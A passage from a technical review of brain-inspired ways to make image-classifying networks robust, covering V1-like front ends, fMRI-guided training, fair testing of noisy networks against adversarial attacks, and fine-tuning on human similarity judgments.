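To find out why, Barbulescu and colleagues estimated how much each group of filters affects the rest of the network. They multiplied the number of filters in the group by their average response and by the average weight the next layer gives them. In the uniform network, the most influential filters had very fine stripes in very small patches. Monkey V1 has almost no neurons like these, so the biological network had almost no such filters.

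The researchers reject the idea that the biological network simply blurs its input, because both networks have similar numbers of high-frequency filters. But by their measure, the most influential filters in the biological network respond most to somewhat lower frequencies. A difference in spatial frequency could still explain part of the gain, as it may in the mouse experiments.

The experiment also does not support the title's claim that a match to V1 is *necessary*, because it compared the biological distribution with only one alternative. Leaving out the very fine, very small filters might be enough, and an engineer could do that without monkey data. A later result also counts against the claim. When Piper and colleagues removed the V1 filters from a network that also simulated earlier stages of vision, its average accuracy on corruptions rose slightly, from 41.9% to 42.7%.

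### Adding the retina and thalamus

Signals from the eye pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, before they reach V1. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, simulated the retina and this relay with a block of fixed operations. The block begins by adjusting for brightness:

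$$x_{\text{adapted}} = \frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x}$$

where *x̄* is the average brightness around a pixel. If the light doubles, the top and bottom of the fraction both double and the output stays the same. The block then subtracts a wide local average from a narrow one, which picks out spots and edges and gives little response to even surfaces. One of its pathways also divides each response by the local contrast, so that faint edges produce responses closer to those of strong ones.

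The researchers tested this block on its own ("RetinaNet") and with the V1 filters after it ("EVNet"), again on Tiny ImageNet and without noise. The figures below are relative gains in average accuracy on corrupted images, so a rise from 20% to 22% would count as a 10% gain.

| Front end | Gain with ResNet18 | Gain with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 filters only (VOneNet) | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina and thalamus only (RetinaNet) | 12.7% | 13.7% |
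| Both (EVNet) | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The earlier stages helped both networks, but the V1 filters alone did little for VGG16. These results don't show that the biology matters, because engineers have long used similar filters and brightness corrections in ordinary image processing. The study did not compare the block with one that used the same operations but non-biological settings.

In 2025, Piper and colleagues moved to ImageNet, fitted the early block to recordings from the relay and added noise to both stages. The resulting EVNet classified 41.9% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 40.4% for the VOneNet and 38.8% for ResNet50, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 70.4%. Training on randomly altered images helped much more. An ordinary ResNet50 trained this way, using a method called PRIME, reached 52.6% on corrupted images and 76.0% on clean ones. Adding either front end to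 the PRIME-trained network raised its accuracy on corrupted images by less than one percentage point.

They also removed parts of the EVNet one at a time, which shows whether likeness and robustness change together. One likeness test compares 22 response properties, such as preferred stripe spacing, with those of real V1 neurons. Removing the pathway for large, color-blind cells lowered this score from 0.826 to 0.763 but left accuracy on corrupted images almost unchanged, at 42.2%. Removing the pathway that carries color raised the score to 0.845 and shape bias from 49% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 34.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about the same proportion, so the network had become worse at recognizing objects in general, and its greater likeness had not made it more robust.

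### What the noise does under attack

Gabor filters alone offer little protection against attacks. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports gains of up to 9% from putting the filters into the first layers of ordinary networks and changing nothing else. In one case, accuracy on attacked handwritten digits rose from 4.39% to 7.94%.

Noise can help because a small attack may shift the activations by less than the noise does. The later layers have learned to cope with noisy activations, so the attack has little effect on their output. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather et al., 2021) tested this by training a simple classifier to tell the noisy activations for a clean image from those for attacked versions of it. The two sets overlapped for small attacks and became easier to separate as the attacks grew, which is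 when VOneNets begin to fail. More noise can hide larger attacks, but it makes different objects harder to tell apart, so accuracy on clean images falls.

Adversarial training keeps the effect of an attack small as activations pass through the network, whereas in a VOneNet the effect grows. So two networks can both be more robust and more V1-like than an ordinary network, but for different reasons.

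Su and Kempe measured the contributions of the filters and the noise separately on CIFAR-10, using a small three-layer network and attacks of 8/255, the usual size for these images. They also tried a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed mathematical procedure that filters an image at several scales and needs no animal data.

| First stage or training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack, version for random networks |
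|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters, neuron-like noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets, constant noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Alone, neither the V1 filters nor the noise gave much protection against PGD, but together they gave some. However, the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that VOneNets with one component removed still resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. The size of the attacks may explain the difference, since Su and Kempe note that the original tests used attacks as small as one-sixteenth the size of theirs.

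The wavelet network's front end used no monkey data, yet the network was about twice as robust to PGD as the V1 network, whose front end was built from such data. The two networks had similar accuracy on clean images. The wavelet network's first stage also reduced the image to a much coarser grid, which may explain part of its advantage.

Su and Kempe also conclude that the noise has to be neuron-like, because V1 filters with constant noise had almost no robustness to PGD. But their constant noise may have been too weak. Its standard deviation was at most 0.35, while the formula above gives neuron-like noise a standard deviation of at least 0.76, even when the activation is zero. When Dapello and colleagues scaled constant noise to match the average strength of neuron-like noise, the resulting VOneNet performed about as well as the original.

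### Testing a noisy network fairly

Hoak and colleagues surveyed over a hundred networks and found only a weak correlation between average likeness and robustness, but they had to leave out all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute the failure to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how robust VOneNets are. That warning is reasonable, but the survey gives no evidence about VOneNets' robustness, because a failed run does not measure it.

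Noise interferes with attacks in several ways. The gradient that PGD follows depends partly on the noise, which changes from pass to pass, so some of the attacker's steps don't help. Attacks without gradients compare the network's outputs before and after a small change to the image, and noise can hide the difference. The network may also classify the same attacked image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next, so a single pass isn't enough to tell whether the attack worked.

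The standard remedy for the gradients is to average them over *k* passes with different noise *ξ*:

$$\nabla L \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla L\big(f(x;\xi_i),\,y\big)$$

A fair test should increase *k* and the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. It should also include attacks that don't use gradients and an attack designed for the network, and it should measure accuracy over repeated passes.

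Piper and colleagues met part of this standard in their 2025 study. Their PGD attack averaged over 10 passes and took 64 steps. On a sample of 500 images, averaging over up to 64 passes made the attack only slightly stronger, and taking more than about 32 steps added little. Accuracy also fell to zero at 16/255, as it should when the perturbation is large enough. But they used only PGD, so they could not check whether an attack that doesn't use gradients would lower accuracy further.

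Su and Kempe used both PGD with averaged gradients and a version of AutoAttack made for random networks, which shows that AutoAttack can be run on the VOneBlock. AutoAttack left the V1 network with 27.6% accuracy, slightly more than the adversarially trained network, while PGD left it with 9.5%, less than a third of the adversarially trained network's accuracy. The 9.5% figure is the better estimate because it comes from the more damaging attack, and a stronger attack might lower it further. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, far smaller than those VOneNets were designed for. Neither study ran the full set of tests on VOneNets trained on ImageNet.

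Some evidence suggests that the protection is not just masking. Dapello and colleagues trained a speech-recognition network with noise, then attacked it with the noise switched off so that randomness could not disturb the gradients. It was still considerably more robust than a network trained without noise, and they report the same for VOneNets. Training with noise therefore changed how the later layers work, although this test does not rule out masking from other causes.

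## Guiding networks with human brain scans

V1 is only the first stage of the ventral stream. If the brain's robustness builds up along the stream, later areas should make better training targets. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this with human brain scans in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. They trained seven copies of one network, each to match a different visual area, and the copies matched to later areas resisted adversarial attacks better. Their controls show that the target has to carry information about the picture, but they don't show that this information has to come from a brain.

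### From scans to training targets

The scans come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record people's brain activity as they looked at thousands of everyday photographs. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. It measures these changes in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The voxels were 1.8 millimeters wide, so each one combines the activity of a great many neurons. The main results come from the participant with the cleanest data, who saw 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times.

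Shao and colleagues used responses from seven brain areas. V1, V2 and V4 are the early and middle stages of visual processing. The four later areas are LO (lateral-occipital), which processes shape; VO (ventral-occipital), which responds more strongly to objects; PHC (posterior parahippocampal cortex), which responds more strongly to scenes; and TO (temporal-occipital), which lies in front of LO.

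The participant had never seen the ImageNet pictures used to train the classifier, so the researchers used predicted brain responses as targets instead of measured ones. For each brain area, they trained a separate ResNet18 to predict that area's response to a photograph, using 8,859 photographs for training and 982 for testing. They then froze these predictors and ran them on the ImageNet pictures. To keep these pictures similar to the photographs the participant had seen, they used only the 50 ImageNet categories that an existing classifier assigned most often to those photographs.

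On the test photographs, all seven predictors did far better than predictors trained on shuffled responses, whose predictions had almost no correlation with the real responses. Their accuracy on ImageNet pictures is unknown, since there were no scans to compare with. Predicted responses are less noisy than measured ones, which was an advantage in the mouse and monkey experiments. But the classifier is then learning from another artificial network, whose information about the brain comes only from responses to fewer than 9,000 photographs.

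### Two outputs and four controls

The classifier is a ResNet18 with two outputs that share all the earlier layers. One names the category. The other is a single layer of weights that tries to reproduce the predicted brain response, a list of 1,084 numbers in the case of V1. The loss for one picture *x* is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\lVert n(z) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

where *z* holds the shared activations, *n* is the second output, *g*(*x*) is the predicted response and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. The second output can only take weighted sums of *z*, so training has to bring information about the brain response into the shared activations. The category output uses the same activations, so its decisions change too. Before testing, the researchers removed the second output and attacked only the classifier.

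They compared the seven guided networks with four controls.

| Control | Target for the second output | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | No second output | Ordinary training is enough |
| Random | Output of an untrained predictor with random weights | Any extra target helps |
| V1-shuffle | V1 response predicted for a different picture | The statistics of V1 responses help |
| TO-shuffle | TO response predicted for a different picture | The statistics of TO responses help |

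### More robustness from later areas

Under PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, the four controls were about equally vulnerable, and all seven guided networks were less vulnerable than the controls. Guidance from V1 or V2 gave similar protection, and V4 gave more. LO, VO and PHC gave still more, and TO gave the most. Shao and colleagues found a similar order in three other participants.

The size of the gain is harder to establish, because Shao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. A network that falls from 80% to 40% gets the same score as one that falls from 60% to 30%. Slides for a 2024 talk, *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues), give the largest increase in accuracy as 22%. In a later study of spatial frequency, the group used attack limits from 1/255 to 7/255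 and noted that the guided networks differed clearly from the controls at 4/255. The VOneNet had almost no accuracy left at that size, although it had to choose among 1,000 categories instead of 50.

None of the networks in the 2024 study had adversarial training, so the study doesn't directly compare brain guidance with the standard defense. In the mouse study, adversarial training far outperformed the brain-based target, and it is unclear how much of that gap would close if the target came from a late human brain area.

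The areas ranked in the same order under several other attacks, including a one-step attack, two attacks with an ℓ2 limit, and AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result is the most useful because AutoAttack does not rely on gradients alone, and the guided networks have no internal noise to interfere with it. On CIFAR-100 the order was the same but the gains were smaller. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because its images, which are 32 pixels wide, differ too much from the photographs people viewed in the scanner.

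To test another task, they froze the shared layers, removed both outputs and trained a new component to write captions from the activations. They then attacked the pictures and scored the captions by how many of their words also appeared in captions written by people. Networks guided by later areas again did better, so their robustness does not depend on the original category output.

*Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness* (Shao, 2025) concludes from this work that robustness comes from the way representations change along the ventral stream, not from any single area. But data quality could also explain the order, or at least TO's place at the top, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, because TO had the least noisy scans and the most accurate predictor. It would also be odd for object recognition to peak in TO, which is better known for responding to motion.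 To test whether data quality explains TO's lead, researchers could train the TO predictor on fewer photographs until it was no more accurate than the V1 predictor, then check whether TO still gave more protection.

fMRI is too slow to separate the first response of an early visual area, such as V1, from the signals that later areas send back to it. A network guided by V1 scans may therefore also be learning something about later processing.

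Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through the scalp. It is much faster than fMRI but locates the activity only roughly. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used human EEG as the second training target and found a small benefit. This is some evidence that the effect does not depend on fMRI. It doesn't reveal much about the order of the brain areas, because each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many of them.

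### Smoother than weight decay

Shao and colleagues also measured how steeply the loss changes around each picture. Their smoothness score is

$$S(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\lVert \nabla L(x') \big\rVert_2\Big)$$

They could not find the steepest point exactly, so they used the gradient at the adversarial image that PGD found. A perfectly flat surface scores 1, a gradient of length 0.5 scores 0.61, and a gradient of length 2 scores 0.14. The guided networks were smoother than the controls at every distance tested. Later areas again gave higher scores, except that V2 scored slightly below V1.

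To see whether smoothness alone explained the gains, the researchers compared guidance with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, chosen to cover a range of smoothness similar to that of the guided networks. More weight decay made the networks more robust. The researchers then attacked the unguided network and tested the resulting images on both the guided and the weight-decay networks. At equal smoothness, the guided networks classified more of these images correctly.

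This is evidence that guidance does more than smooth the loss. Gradient masking can't explain the result either, because the attack never used the guided networks' gradients. But images made to fool one network tend to fool others that represent pictures in a similar way. The weight-decay networks' representations had stayed close to the unguided network's, while the guided networks' had moved away, so the test partly measured how much each network differed from the unguided one. Being different was not enough by itself, though, since the network trained on the untrained predictor's output also had unusual representations and was more vulnerable to these images than the guided networks were. Attacking the guided and weight-decay networks directly and comparing them at equal smoothness would be a stricter test.

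### The missing control for a late area

In the spatial-frequency study, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to "information uniquely encoded in ventral stream representations", but the controls support only part of this claim.

In the shuffled controls, each target came from a randomly chosen picture. The second output could then do no better than give the average response every time, which doesn't require the shared activations, so the penalty had little effect on the rest of the network. This may be why shuffled targets didn't help here, although they had helped in the mouse study.

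The untrained predictor is a stronger control in one respect, because its target was tied to the right picture and probably fairly smooth. Even with random weights, a network tends to give similar outputs for similar pictures. This target did not help, so smoothness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But random weights capture very little about what a picture shows, and the outputs may have varied so little between pictures that there was almost nothing to learn.

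So the experiments don't rule out that any smooth target with information about the picture's content would work as well as TO. A control for this could use the late-layer activations of another image classifier, or a language model's numerical representation of a written description of each picture. Pixel similarity matched the mouse-based target in several tests, but it would be a poor control because late visual areas respond more to objects and scenes than to patterns of brightness.

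For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give this target as many dimensions as the TO response, add noise until it was equally hard to predict, and train a predictor of the same design on the same 8,859 photographs. They would also need a control for the order of the areas, and could use early, middle and late layers of an ordinary classifier as targets. If late layers also gave more protection than early ones, the increase in protection from V1 to TO would not be specific to the brain.

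There is some reason to expect a content-based target to do well. Shao and colleagues found that even the unguided networks resembled TO more than V1 or V4. They suggest that TO groups pictures by category, as a classifier does. But every network in the experiment already learned from the category labels, so TO must have added something beyond the correct label. This could be information about which categories are alike, how pictures within a category differ, or what else is in the scene. Another network's activations could supply all of these.

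### Matching categories instead of pictures

A revised version of the 2024 paper, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), narrows down what the brain data contributes. If the brain's response to each picture is treated as a point, pictures of one category, such as dogs, form a cloud of points. In later brain areas, these clouds are smaller and easier to separate with a flat boundary, as the untangling account of the ventral stream predicts. The guided networks acquired the same properties, and those that acquired more of them became more robust.

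The researchers then tried "manifold guidance", which matches the geometry of these clouds without requiring the network to reproduce the response to each picture. Guidance from later areas again gave more robustness, although the researchers claim in the abstract only that the pattern was qualitatively the same.

This makes it easier to test whether the brain scans are necessary. If the network needs only compact, well-separated categories, engineers could produce them from labels, using a penalty that pulls pictures of the same category together and pushes other pictures away. Manifold guidance takes its geometry from the scans, so it does not show whether labels would be enough. For a fair test, the label-based penalty would also have to reproduce the size and spacing of the clouds in each brain area, since V1 and TO differ in these properties.

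Other research complicates the idea that separable categories make a network brain-like. In a talk listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025), Conwell and Bonner compared more than 1,200 networks on 21 geometric measures. A measure associated with learning from few examples predicted the match to human visual cortex better than either recognition accuracy or manifold capacity, which reflects how many categories a network can separate. They conclude that the ventral stream may work more like a store of general-purpose features than like a classifier. They did not measure robustness, so separable categories may still make a network more robust even if they aren't the main thing it shares with the brain.

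### Frequency as an alternative target

The group's 2026 study of spatial frequency does not supply the missing control, because a frequency band describes how coarse or fine the useful detail is, not what the picture shows. A conference abstract on the same work, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), reports no gain in robustness from any of the frequency preferences, but the full paper reports modest gains from low frequencies.

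The full paper includes one comparison that helps show how much the brain data contributed. The guided networks had started from pretrained weights, while most of the frequency-trained networks had started from scratch, so Shao and colleagues trained two more networks using a procedure as close as possible to the guided networks' own. For the first, they scrambled everything except the very lowest frequencies in 80% of the training pictures. Its preference for low frequencies shifted about twice as far as the guided networks' had, but it was no more robust than any of them. For the second, they preserved a varying range of low frequencies, based on different amounts of blur. Its preference shifted up to four times as far, and it became as robust as the network guided by LO.

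Shao and colleagues point out that guidance by LO achieved the same robustness with hardly any shift toward low frequencies, and they reasonably conclude that it probably works in some other way. For an engineer who wants a more robust network, however, altering the training pictures worked as well as guidance by LO, a fairly late visual area, and required no brain scans. Guidance by TO still gave more protection than altering the pictures, and the semantic control would show whether that extra protection depends on brain data.

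## Fine-tuning vision models on human similarity judgments

People's judgments about which pictures are alike are much easier to collect than brain scans, and they also contain information about what the pictures show. Researchers have used these judgments to fine-tune vision networks, which means training an already capable network further. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, describes one such project, called AligNet. After fine-tuning, the networks agreed with people far more often, learned new categories better from a single example and made fewer mistakes on several sets of unfamiliar photographs. But most of the improvement in learning from a single example remained when the researchers left the human judgments out.

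### From odd-one-out choices to ten million triplets

Vision networks usually represent close relatives, such as two breeds of dog, as similar, but they are less reliable about broad categories. One network that AligNet started from represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared textures, colors or backgrounds, whereas people group lizards with other animals.

The THINGS judgments could correct this, but they cover only 1,854 pictures, which is very few for fine-tuning a large network. The researchers therefore used them to adjust one network, the teacher, and had the teacher judge many more pictures. The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, a large network that had learned to match pictures from the web with their captions. If *x* is its list of activations for a picture, the adjusted version is

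$$x' = Wx + b$$

The researchers chose *W* and *b* so that the similarities between adjusted activations reproduced people's odd-one-out choices. They also penalized *W* for departing from a simple rescaling, to preserve the network's existing information about which pictures are close neighbors. Earlier work had shown the need for such a constraint. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), naive transformations toward human judgments make networks worse at other tasks, while a transformation that preserves local structure maintains or slightly improves their performance.

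A single odd-one-out choice doesn't show how sure the person was, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the THINGS answers to estimate the probability of each of the three possible choices in a triplet. The teacher learned to match these probabilities. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of about 67%.

Next, the researchers clustered ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures by the adjusted teacher's activations. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet.

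Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. All the students were Vision Transformers, a design that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Some had originally learned from category labels, some from captions and some from pictures alone. For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *i* and *j* belong together, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

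$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where *S* is the similarity of two pictures' activations and *τ* is a fixed scale, 1 for the teacher and 100 for the students. The loss for a triplet adds up, over the three pairs,

$$p^{\text{teacher}}\,\log\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}}{p^{\text{student}}}$$

An extra penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values.

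Suppose a triplet shows a lizard, a dog and a cucumber. The teacher gives the three pairs similarities of 2, 0.5 and 0, and the student gives them 100, 250 and 50. The formula turns these into the probabilities below. The last column shows a possible result of fine-tuning.

| Pair that belongs together | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
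| Lizard and cucumber | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Dog and cucumber | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The loss falls from 0.86 to 0.04 as the student moves its representation of the lizard closer to that of the dog and away from that of the cucumber. Because the target is a set of probabilities, the student also learns to reproduce the uncertainty in the choice.

### Agreement and hesitation

To test the students on new judgments, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels, in which 473 people answered three kinds of odd-one-out question. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another.

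On coarse triplets, fine-tuning raised the networks' rate of matching the majority choice from 35–57% to 66–69%, where guessing would give 33%. An individual person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The networks could do better than this because a majority choice is less erratic than one person's. Most networks also improved on fine-grained triplets, although the THINGS data contain no such judgments. These results show that the match extended beyond the training pictures, but a network can match odd-one-out choices without representing pictures as people do.

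Levels also records how long people took to answer, which gives a rough indication of how unsure they were. The median was about 2.0 seconds on class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds on coarse ones. People also took longer on triplets that divided opinion, although the correlation was modest, at 0.33 to 0.44 depending on the kind of triplet. For the networks, the researchers measured uncertainty by entropy:

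$$H = -\sum p \log p$$

Entropy is 0 when one choice has all the probability and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. In the lizard example it is 0.75 for both the teacher and the original student, even though they favor different pairs. A network can therefore match people's uncertainty without matching their choices.

On coarse triplets, the original networks' entropy barely correlated with response times (−0.01 to 0.18). After fine-tuning, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.51. Fine-tuning with an unadjusted teacher produced smaller gains and lowered the correlations for one student, DINOv2, so the human data contributed to the increase.

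This could make failures milder if a network were less confident about the cases that people find hard. But an odd-one-out question often has no correct answer, so the test can't show whether the network is calibrated. It also doesn't show whether the network is less confident when it misclassifies a picture.

### Results on unfamiliar pictures

To test generalization, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its activations. With one labeled example per category, fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets. In one of the largest gains, DINOv2, which had learned from unlabeled pictures, became 2.7 times as accurate at recognizing breeds of cats and dogs.

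Fine-tuning also helped on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test distribution shift by using different members of a category for training and testing. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognize poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5 points.

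The average gains were smaller on images with common corruptions (1.8 points) and on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects (1.4 points). The students based on SigLIP got slightly worse on both. The newer SigLIP2 was stronger to begin with and gained less from fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A and the other ImageNet variants, fine-tuning had little effect on SigLIP2 or made it worse, so AligNet's benefits may not carry over to stronger networks.

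None of these tests measures accuracy under an optimized attack such as PGD. Researchers call the photographs in ImageNet-A "natural adversarial examples", but nobody altered them to fool the network being tested. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also compare AligNet with adversarial training and find the two about equally good on average, but they use the same kinds of natural and corrupted images. A standard Vision Transformer with AligNet reached 15.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 8.8% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training did better on renditions, with 50.7% against 40.2%.

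### The contribution of the human judgments

Google DeepMind (2025) said in announcing the work's publication in *Nature* that correcting the differences between networks and people "improves their robustness and ability to generalize". But the AligNet procedure changes several things at once. The student models learn from a strong teacher model, train on more ImageNet images, and train on triplets chosen to contain two related images. Any of these changes could improve robustness or generalization even without human judgments.

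The most informative control, called UnAligNet, repeats the procedure with the original teacher, before it was adjusted to the THINGS data, and so uses no human odd-one-out choices. The table shows how often three students matched the majority choice on coarse triplets.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
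| DINOv2, trained on pictures alone | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on captions | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The human data made the model's similarity judgments much more human-like. In another experiment, 49 people rated the similarity of 200 pairs of pictures on which the AligNet and UnAligNet versions of ViT-B strongly disagreed. Every participant agreed more with the AligNet version.

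One-shot accuracy changed much less. AligNet did better than UnAligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a statistically significant difference but far smaller than the one between AligNet and the original networks. The researchers conclude that the gains in few-shot learning come largely from the teacher and the method of distillation (transferring the teacher's knowledge to the students). Human judgments therefore added a small, consistent benefit. If likeness were the main reason for the gains, two sets of networks that differ so much in likeness should differ more in accuracy.

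The choice of triplets mattered too. Students that learned from random triplets had consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy than those that learned from clustered ones. A random triplet usually contains three unrelated things, so the student gets little practice recognizing what two pictures have in common. When the researchers chose the related pair by ImageNet's category labels instead of by cluster, the results were virtually the same. So ordinary labels can replace the human-adjusted clusters in this step, although the adjusted teacher still supplied the answers.

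The researchers also tried fine-tuning students directly on the THINGS judgments, without a teacher. This almost always lowered one-shot accuracy on ImageNet below that of the original network. The students overfitted, and even on THINGS they agreed with people less than students trained with AligNet did.

The cause of the gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A is less clear, because the UnAligNet comparison covers one-shot accuracy. On BREEDS, even the teacher improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own adjusted judgments, and some students overtook it on one of the four benchmarks. The researchers see this as suggestive evidence that the human data played a larger role there. But BREEDS and AligNet both take their pictures and categories from ImageNet. A student trained on AligNet's triplets may learn that poodles belong with Dalmatians, which is very close to what BREEDS tests. Consistent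 with this, a network trained from scratch on AligNet alone did about as well as the other students on two of the four benchmarks, but it reached only about 27% on one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

### A theory of likeness and learning

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect some benefit from representing objects as humans do. Suppose a teacher and a student know the same objects. The teacher sees a new object and can describe it only by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the cat than to the chair?" Each answer lets the student rule out part of the space in which it represents objects. If the student represents the objects differently from the teacher, some answers will mislead it.

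Let *ε* be the share of such questions on which their representations disagree. The theory treats each disagreement as a random error in a message. Information theory then gives the amount of useful information per answer, in bits:

$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

To place a new object among *n* known objects in a *d*-dimensional space, the student needs a number of answers that grows at least in proportion to *d* log *n* / *C*(*ε*), where *C*(*ε*) is the information each answer carries when teacher and student disagree on a fraction *ε* of questions. With perfect agreement, each answer carries one bit. At 10% disagreement, each carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers. At 30%, it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at 50% the answers carry no information.

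When a student disagrees with the teacher more than 50% of the time, the teacher's answers become useful again because the student can reverse them. A student that disagrees 90% of the time is then misled only 10% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between alignment and few-shot learning, with very aligned and very misaligned networks learning well from few examples and networks in between learning badly.

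The prediction about misaligned networks requires a student set up to reverse the answers and a network whose similarity judgments are nearly the opposite of a person's. A network that has nothing in common with people would disagree with them about half the time, which is the worst case. Real disagreements are also not random, because a network that relies on texture will repeatedly misjudge the same kinds of object.

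Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100 with 1 to 80 examples per category, and the most aligned networks did best at every number of examples. They also compared the networks' accuracy on three sets of unusual images. The table uses the alignment measure that correlated most strongly with performance.

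| Test images | Five most aligned | Five nearest average alignment | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Renditions of objects | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The pattern looks like the predicted U, but the figures don't account for the networks' general ability. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on these tests. After adjusting for ImageNet accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths correlated performance with the squared distance from average alignment, which is large for both very aligned and very misaligned networks. The correlations were statistically significant but only between 0.11 and 0.24, so they explain at most about 6% of the remaining variation. Alignment was a better predictor of one-shot learning on CIFAR-100, where it could explain about 20% of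 the variation. It was a weaker predictor of learning to recognize clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures in the human data.

The test also differs from the theory in placing the bottom of the U at the average alignment of the 491 networks rather than at 50% agreement. The upturn at the low end may also reflect particular families of networks. All the BEiT networks had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, which might be due to their training rather than their misalignment. At the high end, alignment and few-shot accuracy may have shared causes. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet tended to raise both, as did distillation from another network, which fits the AligNet results.

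A theorem in the paper's appendix extends the argument to adversarial examples, defined there as the objects on which teacher and student disagree most. According to the theorem, a more aligned student should disagree less with the teacher even on these objects. But the proof treats the disagreements as random draws, whereas an attacker searches for them, so the theorem gives little assurance about robust accuracy.

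### When human judgments help and when they hurt

People can judge similarity by category, by layout or by fine visual detail, and a network that matches one kind of judgment may not match another. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that a network's agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments correlated strongly with how interpretable it was to people. Its agreement with people about which parts of an image matter did not correlate significantly with either of the two measures of interpretability tested.

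Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, tested which judgments are useful for which tasks. They fine-tuned several networks on NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. The pictures in a triplet show roughly the same content but vary in pose, layout, shape, color or number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was more like a third, and the dataset keeps only triplets on which all the raters agreed. The loss is

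$$L = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{rejected}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\big)$$

where each *d* is the distance between the network's activations for the third picture and for one of the two options. If the chosen picture is at distance 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the loss is 0.03. It reaches zero once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05, so the network then has no reason to change further.

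This helped with tasks that depend on layout and detail. Counting errors fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. In a test of finding the same item of clothing in a shop's photographs, the share of correct first results rose from 8.0% to 11.7% for the network DINO, and from 13.5% to 23.4% for a combination of three networks. Sundaram and colleagues also report that depth estimates improved in 27 of 36 comparisons and object outlines in 16 of 20.

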